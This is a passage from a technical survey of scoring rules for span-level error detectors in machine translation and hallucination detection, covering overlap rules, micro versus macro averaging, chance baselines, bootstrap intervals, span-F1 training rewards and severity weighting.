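Suppose that in the bridge example a critic flags only the word "in" at [18,20), just before the wrong date. It has found no errors, so its F1 is 0 under every rule. If a program adds two characters at each end, the flag becomes [16,22) and includes the "1" of "1932". The any-overlap rule now counts the flag as a full match, so precision is 1, recall is 1 / 2, and F1 rises to 0.67. With MPP, the flag gets 1 / 6 for precision and 1 / 4 for covering the date, and F1 rises only to 0.14.

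Perrella and colleagues conclude that any overlap is unsuitable for evaluating translation critics. Their experiment does show that developers could raise the score by making flags longer, but it doesn't show how much this affects ordinary critics. Their own ranking of 13 critics on the MQM data from WMT 2025 suggests that the effect is modest. No critic's rank differs by more than two places between any overlap and MPP, while the other two rules change the order much more. Four of the 13 illustrate this:

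| Critic | Exact match | Any overlap | MPP | Character overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235b | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 11 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| XCOMET-XL | 12 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| AIP, secondary submission | 1 | 7 | 6 | 12 |

These ranks come from scores that pool the spans of all translations. XCOMET is a family of models trained on human error marks. AIP is the tagged-span critic by Yeom and colleagues, who told their model to mark the shortest span that covers the core error. That may be why AIP came first under exact match but twelfth under character overlap, where a short span marked inside a long reference span has low recall.

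The danger is greater if developers tune a critic to raise its score, since tuning could exploit any weakness in the rule. Two useless critics illustrate such weaknesses. One flags the whole 57-character bridge sentence as a single error. The other flags only the first character of each human span, "1" and "e". The table compares their F1 with that of the original critic.

| Matching rule | Original critic | Whole sentence | One character per error |
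|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any overlap, one to one | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| IoU of at least 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IoU of at least 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Character overlap | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| MPP | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 |

Only MPP and the IoU threshold of 0.25 rank the original critic first. One sentence can't establish that either rule is safe in general, but researchers can run the same two critics on their own test set before they choose a rule. This takes a few lines of code and no further annotation.

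### Why character overlap favors long errors

A critic that flags the whole sentence gets a character-overlap recall of 1, and the human also marked 21 of the 57 characters it flags. That is enough to outscore a critic that looked for errors. The score also gives more weight to errors with longer reference spans. In the bridge sentence, "entirely by tolls" accounts for 17 of the 21 characters the human marked, or 81 percent. The wrong date accounts for 19 percent, although the human called it the major error.

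Consider two critics that each find one of the errors and mark it perfectly. Both have a precision of 1.

| What the critic flags | Character-overlap recall | Character-overlap F1 | MPP recall | MPP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1932" | 4/21 = 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "entirely by tolls" | 17/21 = 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Perrella and colleagues object to this weighting because in MQM and ESA each span stands for one error, and the annotator sets its severity regardless of its length. A wrong digit can matter more than a clumsy clause. Their argument is persuasive for tests that use those protocols, but weaker where length does reflect the amount of damage, as when annotators mark every sentence that a model invented.

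*Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) shows the effect in a system that detects errors in translations of dialectal Arabic. The developers widened the system's flags after finding that this raised the official score, which is the average of a character-overlap F1 and an F1 for error classes. That score rose by 0.0090 in cross-validation. Under MPP the gain was only 0.0019, because the added characters covered more of the reference spans but made each matched flag less precise. Both gains are small, but a team using only the official score would have thought the change several times more valuable.

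### A single character inside the reference

Span Coverage F1 has the opposite weakness, because its containment rule gives a flag that covers one character of a long reference span the same credit as a flag that covers all of it. Belikova and Rykov tested this on Mu-SHROOM, a set of model outputs in which several people marked the hallucinations. When they flagged a single character inside each reference span, the flags covered 3.1 percent of the marked characters on average. Span Coverage F1 was still 1.000, while character-overlap F1 was 0.057.

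They propose the rule because human spans often nest. In 22.3 percent of 6,280 pairs of differing annotations of the same English outputs, one annotator's marks fell inside the other's, and both had marked the same number of separate pieces. In these cases, both annotators seem to have noticed the same thing, but one marked it more narrowly.

To see how the rules respond, Belikova and Rykov treated one annotator's marks as a critic's and used the other annotators' marks as the reference. One version of the reference, the majority, contained the characters that more than half of the others had marked, and a second, the union, contained every character that at least one of them had marked. They also examined the cases in which the held-out annotator's marks lay strictly inside the union and had the same number of pieces.

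| Score | Majority reference | Union reference | Marks nested in the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Character-overlap F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

The held-out marks were identical for both references, yet when the reference became wider, Span Coverage F1 almost doubled and exact match fell by three quarters. A high Span Coverage F1 may therefore reflect wide reference spans more than a precise critic. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting it with a measure of overlap, to show both whether the flags lie inside the marked regions and how much of those regions they cover.

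### One flag for two errors, or two flags for one

When a flag overlaps several reference spans, one-to-one matching can count it for only one of them, while many-to-many matching can count it for all. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2022) used many-to-many matching on any overlap in *MATESE*, because existing span scores required exact boundaries and they wanted to measure how often their translation critic marked a true error at least partially. Precision was the share of flags that touched any reference span, and recall was the share of reference spans that any flag touched. In their example, two of three flags touched a reference span, and both reference spans were touched, so precision was 2/3 and recall was 2/2.

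Very long flags score even higher without the one-to-one requirement. A single flag on the whole bridge sentence touches both human spans, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1. One-to-one matching lowers its recall to 1/2.

Perrella and colleagues (2026) compare the approaches on the translation "The quick brown fox jumps". The human marks "The", "quick" and "fox" as three separate errors. The critic flags "The quick" as one error and "fox" as another.

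MPP can pair "The quick" with either "The" or "quick", and it uses the pairing that gives the higher F1. The flag has nine characters including the space. It shares five of them with "quick" and three with "The", so "quick" is the better partner and "The" remains unmatched:

$$P = \frac{5/9 + 1}{2} = \frac{7}{9} \approx 0.78, \qquad R = \frac{0 + 1 + 1}{3} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67$$

The WMT tasks of 2019 and 2020 used a rule similar to MPP but paired each span with whichever span on the other side it overlapped most, so "The" and "quick" could both match the same flag. Precision is again 7 / 9, but recall is 1. A character-overlap score counts shared characters without pairing spans. The human marked 11 characters, and the critic marked those and the space, so precision is 11 / 12 and recall is 1.

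| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPP, one to one | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Best partner for each span (WMT 2019–2020) | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Character overlap | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Whether the critic deserves full recall depends on whether "The quick" counts as one error or two. The number matters under MQM because each error adds to the penalty. Perrella and colleagues give the extreme example of a critic that flags each of the 11 marked characters as a separate error. Its character-overlap F1 is 1, but if every error is minor, the translation's penalty is 11 points when it should be 3. Under MPP, only three of the 11 flags can be paired with a marked error, and F1 is 0.28.

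The reverse problem occurs when several flags split one error. Suppose a critic flags "entirely" and "by tolls" separately, and the human span is "entirely by tolls". Together the flags cover 16 of the span's 17 characters, so the character-overlap F1 is 0.97. MPP can match only one flag to the human span, so it counts the other as a false alarm. Precision is 1 / 2, recall is 8 / 17, and F1 is 0.48.

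That seems harsh if a reader would take the two flags as one complaint. Belikova and Rykov test a compromise, DetEval-1D, adapted from a score for systems that find text in images. It accepts a group of flags if at least 40 percent of each flag lies inside the reference span and together they cover at least 80 percent of it. Each span in the group gets a credit of 0.8. The two flags on "entirely by tolls" meet both conditions, so precision and recall are both 0.8. However, the 80 percent requirement makes the rule strict about narrow flags. In the nested Mu-SHROOM cases, where one annotator's marks lay inside the union of the others', the average DetEval-1D score was only 0.281.

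Perrella and colleagues concede that neither one-to-one nor many-to-many matching is always better and that the choice may depend on what the evaluation is for. They chose one-to-one because in MQM a critic should get full marks only if both the positions and the number of errors are correct. Rules without this requirement mainly measure whether the critic marked the right places.

One-to-one matching also needs a method for choosing the pairs. WMT (2026) plans to use optimal matching for its error-span task and allows a greedy method if the optimal one takes too much computation. The two can give different results. Suppose the human marks "The quick" and "fox", while the critic flags "The" and "quick brown fox". A greedy method first pairs "quick brown fox" with "The quick", because their five-character overlap is the largest. This leaves "The" and "fox" without partners, and the MPP F1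 is 0.21. Optimal matching pairs "The" with "The quick" and "quick brown fox" with "fox", which gives 0.63. Such cases require long or closely spaced spans, so they may be rare, but researchers should say which method they used.

### Choosing a rule for the purpose

If a person will read the critique, a flag only has to point to the right place, since the reader can see where the error begins and ends. Counting any overlap as a match, with one-to-one matching, measures this directly. Popov and colleagues use this as their main rule for translation critics because they mainly want to know whether the critic located the error. *REDACT* (2026), a test of systems that detect personal information, also prefers this rule because boundaries may vary even when the detection is correct. The same rule would be risky for a program that blacks out whatever the system flags, because a flag on half a phone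 number would count as a full success. The rule also favors long flags, so the score should be reported with the average lengths of the critic's flags and the reference spans.

Character overlap suits a critic whose flags will guide training. In TEXT2GRAD, for example, a wrong flag of 20 words does more harm than a wrong flag of two, so long spans should carry more weight. The critic's precision of 0.38 on the bridge sentence means that the human considered 62 percent of the text it would penalize to be correct. Researchers can count the policy's tokens instead of characters to match the training signal more closely.

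MPP is the best supported of these rules for comparing critics on MQM or ESA data. It gives each error the same weight whatever its length, and it was the rule whose score fell gradually in the experiment with extended flags. WMT has adopted it as the main score for its 2026 error-span task, with an added weight for severity. However, the evidence for it comes from machine translation, so anyone testing a reward model on essays or medical advice would need to repeat the extension experiment on that kind of text.

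Exact match makes sense when a program will replace the flagged text. If the critic flags "opened in 1932" instead of just "1932" and the program substitutes "1934", the sentence becomes "The bridge 1934 and was paid entirely by tolls." Exact match can also work for errors with obvious boundaries, such as wrong numbers or names, provided the guidelines fix the boundaries in advance. Span Coverage F1 is useful when annotators marked whole claims or rough areas and the critic's task is to find the faulty phrase inside them, but it needs to be used with an overlap score.

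Scoring a critic with two rules can also separate how well it finds errors from how well it marks their boundaries. Popov and colleagues scored a Claude-based version of their critic with both any overlap and MPP. Recall was almost the same, at 47.8 percent with any overlap and 45.9 percent with MPP, but precision fell from 46.9 to 30.6 percent. Dividing the MPP figures by the any-overlap figures suggests that the flags covered roughly 96 percent of the text in the human spans they matched, but only about 65 percent of the text in those flags lay inside the human spans. The critic's main boundary problem was therefore flags that were too long, and a prompt asking for shorter spans might help.

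## Computing one score for a whole test set

A matching rule scores a single output, but a test set may contain thousands of outputs, many with no errors. Researchers must decide how to combine the results and how much credit a critic gets for leaving a correct output unmarked. These decisions can move a critic from last place to first even when its flags stay the same.

### Pooling spans or averaging outputs

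Micro-averaging pools the spans of all outputs and computes precision, recall and F1 once. Macro-averaging computes F1 for each output and takes the mean. An output with ten errors therefore affects the micro-averaged score much more than an output with one error does, but both have the same influence on the macro-averaged score.

Suppose a test set has ten outputs. Six are clean, and four contain two errors each. Critic A marks the exact span of one error in each faulty output, but raises one false alarm in each of three clean outputs. Critic B flags nothing.

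Critic A has 7 flags, of which 4 are correct, and there are 8 errors to find. Its precision is 4 / 7 ≈ 0.57, its recall is 4 / 8 = 0.50, and its micro F1 is 0.53. Critic B finds nothing, so its micro F1 is 0. The macro scores come from the F1 of each output:

| Outputs | Number | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Clean, with a false alarm from A | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with no flags | 3 | 1 | 1 |
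| **Macro F1** | 10 | **0.57** | **0.60** |

Macro-averaging favors critics that flag nothing. Such a critic scores 1 on every clean output and 0 on every faulty one, so its macro F1 equals the share of clean outputs in the test set.

But a few outputs with many errors can dominate a micro-averaged score. If the test set gains an eleventh output with 20 errors and Critic A marks them all exactly, its micro F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.87, while its macro F1 rises only from 0.57 to 0.61.

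### Conventions for empty sets

The score of 1 for an unflagged clean output follows the convention of Perrella and colleagues. Some convention is necessary because precision and recall both become 0 / 0 when nobody has marked anything. Other conventions give very different macro scores for the same two critics:

| Treatment of clean outputs | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| An unflagged clean output scores 1 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
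| An unflagged clean output scores 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Leave out clean outputs without flags | 0.38 | 0 |
| Leave out all clean outputs | 0.67 | 0 |

None of these conventions is satisfactory. Giving a critic 0 for correctly flagging nothing penalizes a right answer, and leaving out all clean outputs hides Critic A's three false alarms. A macro F1 is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which convention they used. Micro-averaging mostly avoids the problem, since a whole test set almost always contains some flags and some errors.

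### Deleting flags at random

Perrella and colleagues suspected that macro-averaging favors critics that flag too little. They took the four language models whose flags they had extended in their earlier experiment and randomly deleted some of the flags. In their test sets from 2022 to 2024, the share of translations without a marked error ranged from 19 percent (Chinese–English, 2023) to 77 percent (English–Spanish, 2024).

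As they deleted more flags, the micro-averaged scores fell and the macro-averaged scores rose, whether they used exact match, any overlap or MPP. They then chose the deletions more deliberately, removing a model's flag wherever it was the only one in a translation. Macro F1 rose further, but micro F1 did not improve.

In Critic A's results, for example, deleting a false alarm raises the score of a clean output from 0 to 1, while deleting a correct flag lowers the score of a faulty output from 0.67 to 0. If a program deletes each flag with probability 0.5, Critic A's macro F1 rises on average from 0.57 to 0.58. Micro F1 drops to about 0.35 because recall halves to 0.25 while precision stays at about 0.57.

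The macro score is a poor measure of how well a critic locates errors, because it rose when flags were deleted at random. The deletions removed correct flags as readily as false ones, so the critics became no better at telling errors from correct text. The score could still be defended for a publisher who has to check every flagged text by hand, since a critic with mostly false flags may do less damage there when it flags less.

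The ranking of 13 critics on the MQM data from WMT 2025 shows a similar pattern. Precision and recall in this table are micro-averaged MPP scores in percent, and the ranks are also based on MPP.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | Micro rank | Macro rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235b | 17.36 | 31.45 | 1 | 10 |
| GemSpanEval-QE | 16.33 | 28.61 | 2 | 4 |
| AIP, secondary submission | 37.34 | 11.99 | 6 | 3 |
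| AIP, primary submission | 35.18 | 10.30 | 10 | 2 |
| AutoLQA41 | 24.42 | 5.79 | 13 | 1 |

AutoLQA41, a fine-tuned GPT model, has the lowest recall of the 13 critics. It ranks first under macro-averaging with all four matching rules that Perrella and colleagues apply, but 11th or 13th under micro-averaging. The two AIP submissions have the next lowest recall and rank second and third in every macro-averaged ranking.

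### WMT's choice of measure

The official score at WMT 2025 was a micro-averaged character-overlap F1, with half credit where the critic marked the right text but gave the wrong severity. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, computed it separately for 16 language pairs and then averaged the results, so each language pair had the same weight regardless of its number of errors. They also published macro scores. The averages for the three primary submissions, in percent, were:

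| Critic | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GemSpanEval | 13.47 | 13.53 |
| AIP | 11.63 | 30.33 |
| AutoLQA | 9.11 | 15.93 |

GemSpanEval had the highest official score but the lowest macro score, which was less than half of AIP's. Lavie and colleagues suggest that AIP does well on typical translations but worse on a few heavily weighted segments or language pairs. For example, many translations into Egyptian Arabic were in the wrong dialect, and annotators marked entire segments as errors. AIP's micro F1 for that language pair was 4.63 percent and its macro F1 was 18.86 percent. These very long spans dominate a pooled character count, so the gap is due as much to the matching rule as to the averaging.

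The macro scores also differ between the two papers. AutoLQA41 ranks first in Perrella and colleagues' macro rankings but sixth of eight in the WMT table. The choice of languages doesn't explain this, because AutoLQA41 is still sixth when the WMT figures are averaged over just the two MQM language pairs. Perrella and colleagues ignored severity, which may explain part of the gap, and a different treatment of empty sets could also contribute. The claim that AutoLQA41 leads under macro-averaging therefore depends on their implementation. The deleted-flag experiment is more direct evidence of the bias.

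When WMT adopted MPP for its 2026 task, it also chose micro-averaging. The task description cites Perrella and colleagues' paper for the measure and gives no further argument. They found that, among the measures they tested, MPP with micro-averaging was the most robust to both longer flags and deleted flags.

WMT had published no results by 7 October 2026, and the conference takes place on 28 and 29 October. The submission site showed participants a score, but this score compared their flags with those of a simple baseline program and served only to catch formatting mistakes. The official comparison will include XCOMET and four general-purpose models, among them Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

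### Reporting clean outputs separately

Micro F1 still depends on how many clean outputs the test set contains. Suppose Critic A's test set had 60 clean outputs instead of 6, and the critic again raised a false alarm in half of them. It would then raise 34 flags, 4 of them correct. Recall would still be 0.50, but precision would fall from 0.57 to 0.12 and micro F1 from 0.53 to 0.19, even though the critic behaves the same way.

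Something like this may have happened at WMT 2025. Perrella and colleagues found that the submitted critics' average precision was 21.57 percent on the MQM data but only 10.19 percent on the ESA data, while average recall was slightly higher on ESA. They point out that the languages differed and that ESA annotators tend to mark fewer errors. Between 27 and 39 percent of translations had no marked error in the MQM data, compared with 45 to 75 percent in the ESA data. The order of the critics also changed, with GemSpanEval-QE ahead of both AIP submissions on MQM but behind both on ESA.

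A separate result for clean outputs makes such differences visible. *LLMs as Span Annotators* introduces a score for outputs in which the critic, the human or both marked nothing:

$$S_\emptyset = \frac{1}{1 + k}$$

Here *k* is the number of spans marked by whichever side marked any. If neither did, *k* is 0 and the score is 1. One false alarm on a clean output gives 1/2 and two give 1/3, whereas F1 would be 0 in both cases. Gamma, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, is undefined if either set is empty, so *LLMs as Span Annotators* uses this score alongside gamma and F1.

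The score treats misses and false alarms alike, since a silent critic also gets 1/3 on an output with two errors. The critic's behavior also determines which outputs the score covers. For Critic A, it covers the six clean outputs and averages 0.75. For Critic B, it covers all ten, because B left the faulty ones unmarked too, and averages 0.73. The two averages aren't directly comparable because they cover different sets of outputs.

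In another of its 2026 tasks, WMT (2026) has participants predict only whether a translation is free of errors. A translation counts as error-free if the annotator marked no spans and gave it at least 85 points out of 100. Error-span submissions enter this task automatically unless their developers opt out, and an empty list of flags counts as a prediction of "error-free".

Because one kind of translation may be much more common than the other, the main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It ranges from −1 to 1, and a critic whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. If the critic correctly leaves *a* clean outputs unflagged, flags *b* faulty ones, wrongly leaves *c* faulty ones unflagged and flags *d* clean ones, then

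$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{ab - cd}{\sqrt{(a+c)(a+d)(b+c)(b+d)}}$$

For Critic A, *a* = 3, *b* = 4, *c* = 0 and *d* = 3, so the MCC is 12 / √504 ≈ 0.53. Critic B gives every output the same verdict, so the formula becomes 0 / 0, which researchers usually count as 0.

Plain counts are probably the most useful addition to a localization score:

| Measure | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean outputs flagged | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
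| Faulty outputs left unflagged | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Micro F1 on faulty outputs only | 0.67 | 0 |

Readers who know how common errors are in their own texts can use these figures to estimate how the critic would perform on those texts. A single F1 for the whole test set isn't enough to make that estimate.

### Scores that chance can reach

A localization score needs a comparison with what a critic could earn without any skill. The simplest baseline flags everything. If a share *q* of all characters is wrong, its precision is *q* and its recall is 1, so its character-overlap F1 is

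$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1 + q}$$

A critic that marks every character as wrong gets an F1 of 0.18 when 10 percent of the characters are wrong and 0.67 when half are. This matters when researchers compare languages or domains. GemSpanEval's highest micro F1 at WMT 2025 was 35.35 percent, on translations from English into Maasai, where annotators often marked the whole segment. A high score on such data may be weak evidence that the critic can find errors.

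High accuracy, the share of tokens labeled correctly, is even easier to achieve when errors are rare. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), only 4 percent of tokens belonged to a marked span. All the detectors had an accuracy of 95 to 96 percent, and a program that marked nothing would have had about 96 percent. Adding a component that models the sequence of labels raised the detectors' best F1 from 0.15 to 0.35 but hardly changed their accuracy.

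Flagging everything is a crude baseline because few real critics do this. Suppose 10 percent of the characters in a test set are wrong, and a critic flags 2 percent of the characters, half of which are wrong. Its recall is 0.10 and its F1 is 0.17, slightly below the baseline's 0.18, even though the characters it flags are five times as likely to be wrong as characters chosen at random.

A stricter test of localization keeps the number and lengths of the critic's flags in each output but moves them to random positions. Any difference in score must then come from where the critic put the flags. Researchers can repeat the random placement a thousand times, score each version with the same matching rule, and check how often a random version scores at least as well as the critic.

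In the bridge sentence, two of the critic's three flags touch a human span, and the flags cover 12 wrong characters. If a program places three flags of the same lengths at random and independently of each other, an average of 2.02 flags touch a human span, and the three together cover an average of 11.5 wrong characters. Random flags do this well because the human marked 37 percent of this short sentence. The critic may have found both errors, but the positions of its flags in this one sentence provide almost no evidence that it did. Over several hundred longer outputs, a critic with real skill should clearly beat random flags.

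Random placement is still a weak baseline for some texts. If most errors are in numbers and names, a program that flags every number would beat it without checking any facts. A simple rule like this is a good additional baseline wherever errors are concentrated in certain kinds of words.

### Confidence intervals

A critic that beats chance may still lead another critic only because of the particular outputs in the test set. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty from the test set. A program draws outputs at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, so some occur several times and others are missing. It then computes the score for this new set and repeats the process several thousand times. The range of the middle 95 percent of the scores is the confidence interval.

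The program should draw whole outputs rather than single spans. Errors in one output are often related, for example when a critic misreads the source text and so raises three false alarms. Drawing the spans separately would treat these as independent evidence and usually make the interval too narrow.

For Critic A, the 95 percent interval of micro F1 runs from about 0.25 to 0.67. Ten outputs are too few for a useful estimate. The interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of outputs, so halving its width takes about four times as many outputs.

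To compare two critics, the program should score both on the same resampled outputs and record the difference each time. Critic B's macro F1 is 0.03 higher than Critic A's, but the interval for this difference runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.5, so ten outputs are too few to tell which critic is better. A larger test set would help with that, but macro-averaging would still favor silent critics.

Neither Perrella and colleagues nor Lavie and colleagues give intervals for their span scores, although Lavie and colleagues use the bootstrap to analyze overall quality scores. Some differences between neighboring ranks are tiny. On the MQM data, for example, XCOMET-XL has a micro-averaged MPP F1 of 17.47 percent and gpt-oss 120b has 17.45 percent, so it would be unwise to conclude that one is better than the other.

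The number of translations can also make a test set seem larger than it is. The MQM data from WMT 2025 contains 3,474 English–Korean translations, but around 20 systems translated the same texts, so there are probably only about 200 source passages. A confusing pun in one passage may mislead the critic in every translation of it. The bootstrap should draw source passages and include all the translations of each one. The same applies to a reward model tested on several responses to each prompt.

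### Span F1 as a training reward

The choice of average also matters when developers use span F1 to train a detector. Reinforcement learning usually gives a reward for each output, so training on span F1 resembles maximizing a macro-averaged score. If the detector gets a reward of 1 for flagging nothing in an error-free output, it could learn to flag too little.

A simple calculation shows the incentive. Suppose the detector believes that an output contains an error with probability *p*, and that its flags would earn an F1 of *f* if it does. Flagging earns *pf* on average and silence earns 1 − *p*, so flagging pays only if

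$$p > \frac{1}{1 + f}$$

A detector that always marks the exact span (*f* = 1) should flag whenever the probability of an error is above 50 percent. This threshold rises as the detector gets worse at placing its flags, to 62.5 percent at *f* = 0.6 and 77 percent at *f* = 0.3.

Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from hallucination detection in *SOPO*. They trained detectors on RAGTruth, a set of language model responses based on source documents, with unsupported passages marked by people. The reward was the character-overlap F1 of each response, or 1 if neither the detector nor the annotators marked anything. All versions started from the same supervised 4-billion-parameter model. The results are in percent, and the last column is the share of responses with hallucinations in which the detector reported a hallucination.

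| Training method | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 | Faulty responses recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | 57.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 86.0 |
| GRPO | 66.4 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 80.5 |
| CAPO | 62.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 84.8 |
| SOPO | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 81.9 |

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a standard method that samples several answers to the same input and reinforces those with above-average rewards. It made the detector more conservative, raising precision by 8.9 points and lowering recall by 4.8. Recall fell most on answers to questions, from 67.4 to 56.1 percent. The detector also missed more of the faulty responses entirely.

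This fits the predicted incentive, but the detector still flagged some spans, and its F1 improved. Whether it flags too few depends on whether the user needs precision or recall more.

The other two methods lost less span recall. According to Dong and colleagues, the developers of the earlier detector RL4HS introduced CAPO (class-aware policy optimization) because a plain span F1 reward had led to imbalanced rewards. SOPO adds a larger model that comments on the detector's reasoning during training and asks guiding questions without revealing the marked spans. SOPO kept span recall almost unchanged but detected fewer faulty responses than the supervised model. The comparison covers one small model and one dataset, so the size of these effects could be quite different with other models or datasets.

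*HARPO* (2026) is closer to the reward models used for general text. Its reward model judges responses and predicts which spans are hallucinated. Adding span supervision to a reward for the overall verdict raised span F1 on RAGTruth from 44.43 to 50.38 percent. The F1 gain alone doesn't show whether the model became more cautious. A supervised model still scored higher on question answering, at 61.26 percent against HARPO's 53.63.

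Some developers avoid the span reward. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), a small language model writes the faulty training examples, but it can't reliably mark where its own errors are. The detector therefore earns a reward only for a correct overall verdict. That removes the need for accurate reference spans, but the reward no longer depends on where the detector places its flags.

Developers who do use span F1 could reduce the incentive to leave outputs unflagged by giving an unflagged clean output a reward *s* of less than 1. Flagging then has the higher expected reward once *p* exceeds *s* / (*s* + *f*). With *f* = 0.6, lowering *s* from 1 to 0.6 reduces the threshold from 62.5 to 50 percent. This would produce more false alarms on clean outputs, so developers would need to track those as well as recall during training.

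## Scoring agreement on severity

A critic can find every error in a text and still misjudge how serious the errors are, which has a large effect on overall quality scores. One of WMT's 2026 tasks computes such a score from a critic's flags by starting at 100 points and subtracting 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. The human's marks on the bridge sentence would give 87.5 points and the critic's flags 85. If the critic had wrongly called "entirely" a major error, its flags would give 77.5, so that label would lower the score by three times as much as the false alarm on "The bridge" did.

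Researchers can include severity in the localization score or score it separately on the errors that both the critic and the human marked.

### Half credit for the wrong severity

In the official score at WMT 2025, Lavie and colleagues gave credit character by character. A character that both the critic and the human marked earned a full point if their severities agreed and half a point if they didn't.

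In the original bridge example, the critic gave both errors the same severity as the human, so its character-overlap F1 stays at 0.45. Suppose instead that it calls "entirely" major. The four shared characters of "1932" still earn 4 points, but the eight characters of "entirely" now earn only 4 instead of 8:

$$P = \frac{8}{32} = 0.25, \qquad R = \frac{8}{21} \approx 0.38, \qquad F_1 \approx 0.30$$

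A critic that gets every severity wrong keeps half of its score. Since the half credit changes only the numerators, anyone who has both versions of F1 can work out how much of the shared text has the wrong severity:

$$\text{share with the wrong severity} = 2\left(1 - \frac{F_1 \text{ with severity}}{F_1 \text{ without severity}}\right)$$

For the bridge sentence, this gives 2 × (1 − 0.30 / 0.45) ≈ 0.67, or 8 of the 12 shared characters. Publishing both scores therefore takes no extra work and lets readers see whether a low result comes from bad locations or bad labels.

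The main objection to half credit is that it ignores the severity of false alarms. The flag on "The bridge" adds 10 characters to the denominator of precision whether the critic calls it minor or major. Perrella and colleagues mention this as a limitation of the WMT scores, and *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the worst case. If a translation has no errors, a critic that flags one minor error gets the same F1 of 0 as a critic that flags several major ones.

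Lyu and colleagues propose a replacement called SoftF1. It gives each character a severity of 1 if it is in a major error, 0.5 if it is in a minor one and 0 if it is unmarked. If *D* is the difference between the critic's and the human's severities, added up over all characters, then

$$P = 1 - \frac{D}{L + S_f}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{D}{L + S_r}$$

where *L* is the length of the text, and *S*<sub>f</sub> and *S*<sub>r</sub> are the total severities that the critic and the human assigned. On a flawless sentence of 57 characters, a false flag on 10 of them would give a SoftF1 of 0.92 if it is minor and 0.84 if it is major.

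This answers the objection but creates another problem, because unmarked text now counts as agreement. On the bridge sentence, the critic gets a SoftF1 of 0.74, while a critic that flags nothing gets 0.80. Lyu and colleagues use SoftF1 partly to choose the best of many candidate annotations from the same model, where a smooth score is useful. As a measure of localization, it favors critics that flag little or nothing, much as macro-averaging does.

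### Weighting errors by severity

WMT handles the objection differently in its 2026 error-span task. It keeps MPP but gives a minor error a weight of 0.25 and a major error a weight of 1. The critic's severity labels set the weights for precision, and the human's labels set them for recall. A matched pair with different severities gets reduced credit.

If *w* is the weight of a span and *c* is the share of credit that a pair keeps, with *c* = 1 when the severities agree, this description corresponds to

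$$P = \frac{\sum_{(f,r) \in M} w_f \, c \, \frac{|f \cap r|}{|f|}}{\sum_f w_f}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_{(f,r) \in M} w_r \, c \, \frac{|f \cap r|}{|r|}}{\sum_r w_r}$$

In the original bridge example, the critic flagged one major error and two minor ones, so its weights add up to 1.5, compared with 1.25 for the human's.

$$P = \frac{1 \times \frac{4}{14} + 0.25 \times 1}{1.5} \approx 0.36, \qquad R = \frac{1 \times 1 + 0.25 \times \frac{8}{17}}{1.25} \approx 0.89$$

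F1 is 0.51, compared with 0.54 for MPP without severity. If the critic had called "The bridge" major, the weights in precision would add up to 2.25 and F1 would fall to 0.38. That change would not have affected the 2025 score.

The task description doesn't state how much credit a mismatched pair loses, and the result depends heavily on it. These are the scores if the critic calls "entirely" major:

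| Credit kept by a mismatched pair | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| One quarter | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| One half | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| All | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

With half credit, the wrong label lowers F1 only from 0.51 to 0.49. If mismatched pairs kept more than about 53 percent of their credit, the critic would score higher by mislabeling the error, because its own labels decide how much each flag counts toward precision. The flag on "entirely" lies inside the human's span, so calling it major gives more weight to the critic's best flag. A critic tuned on this score might learn to call an error major when it is confident of the location and minor when it is unsure, however serious the error is. A large enough discount prevents this, so anyone who reports the score should check which discount their program uses and state it.

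The weights are a convention. A major error counts five times as much as a minor one in the usual MQM formula, four times in WMT's 2026 tasks and twice in SoftF1. For the original bridge example, these ratios give a weighted MPP F1 of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.53. The choice of ratio could matter more for critics that find mostly minor errors.

### Severity on matched pairs

The second approach leaves the localization score alone and compares the labels of the pairs that the matching rule has produced. Suppose a critic and a human have 40 matched pairs:

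| | Critic: major | Critic: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: major** | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **Human: minor** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **Total** | 30 | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 25 of the 40 pairs, or 0.63. A critic that called every error major would also agree on 25, so this figure alone is no evidence that the critic can judge severity.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected from the totals alone, then

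$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

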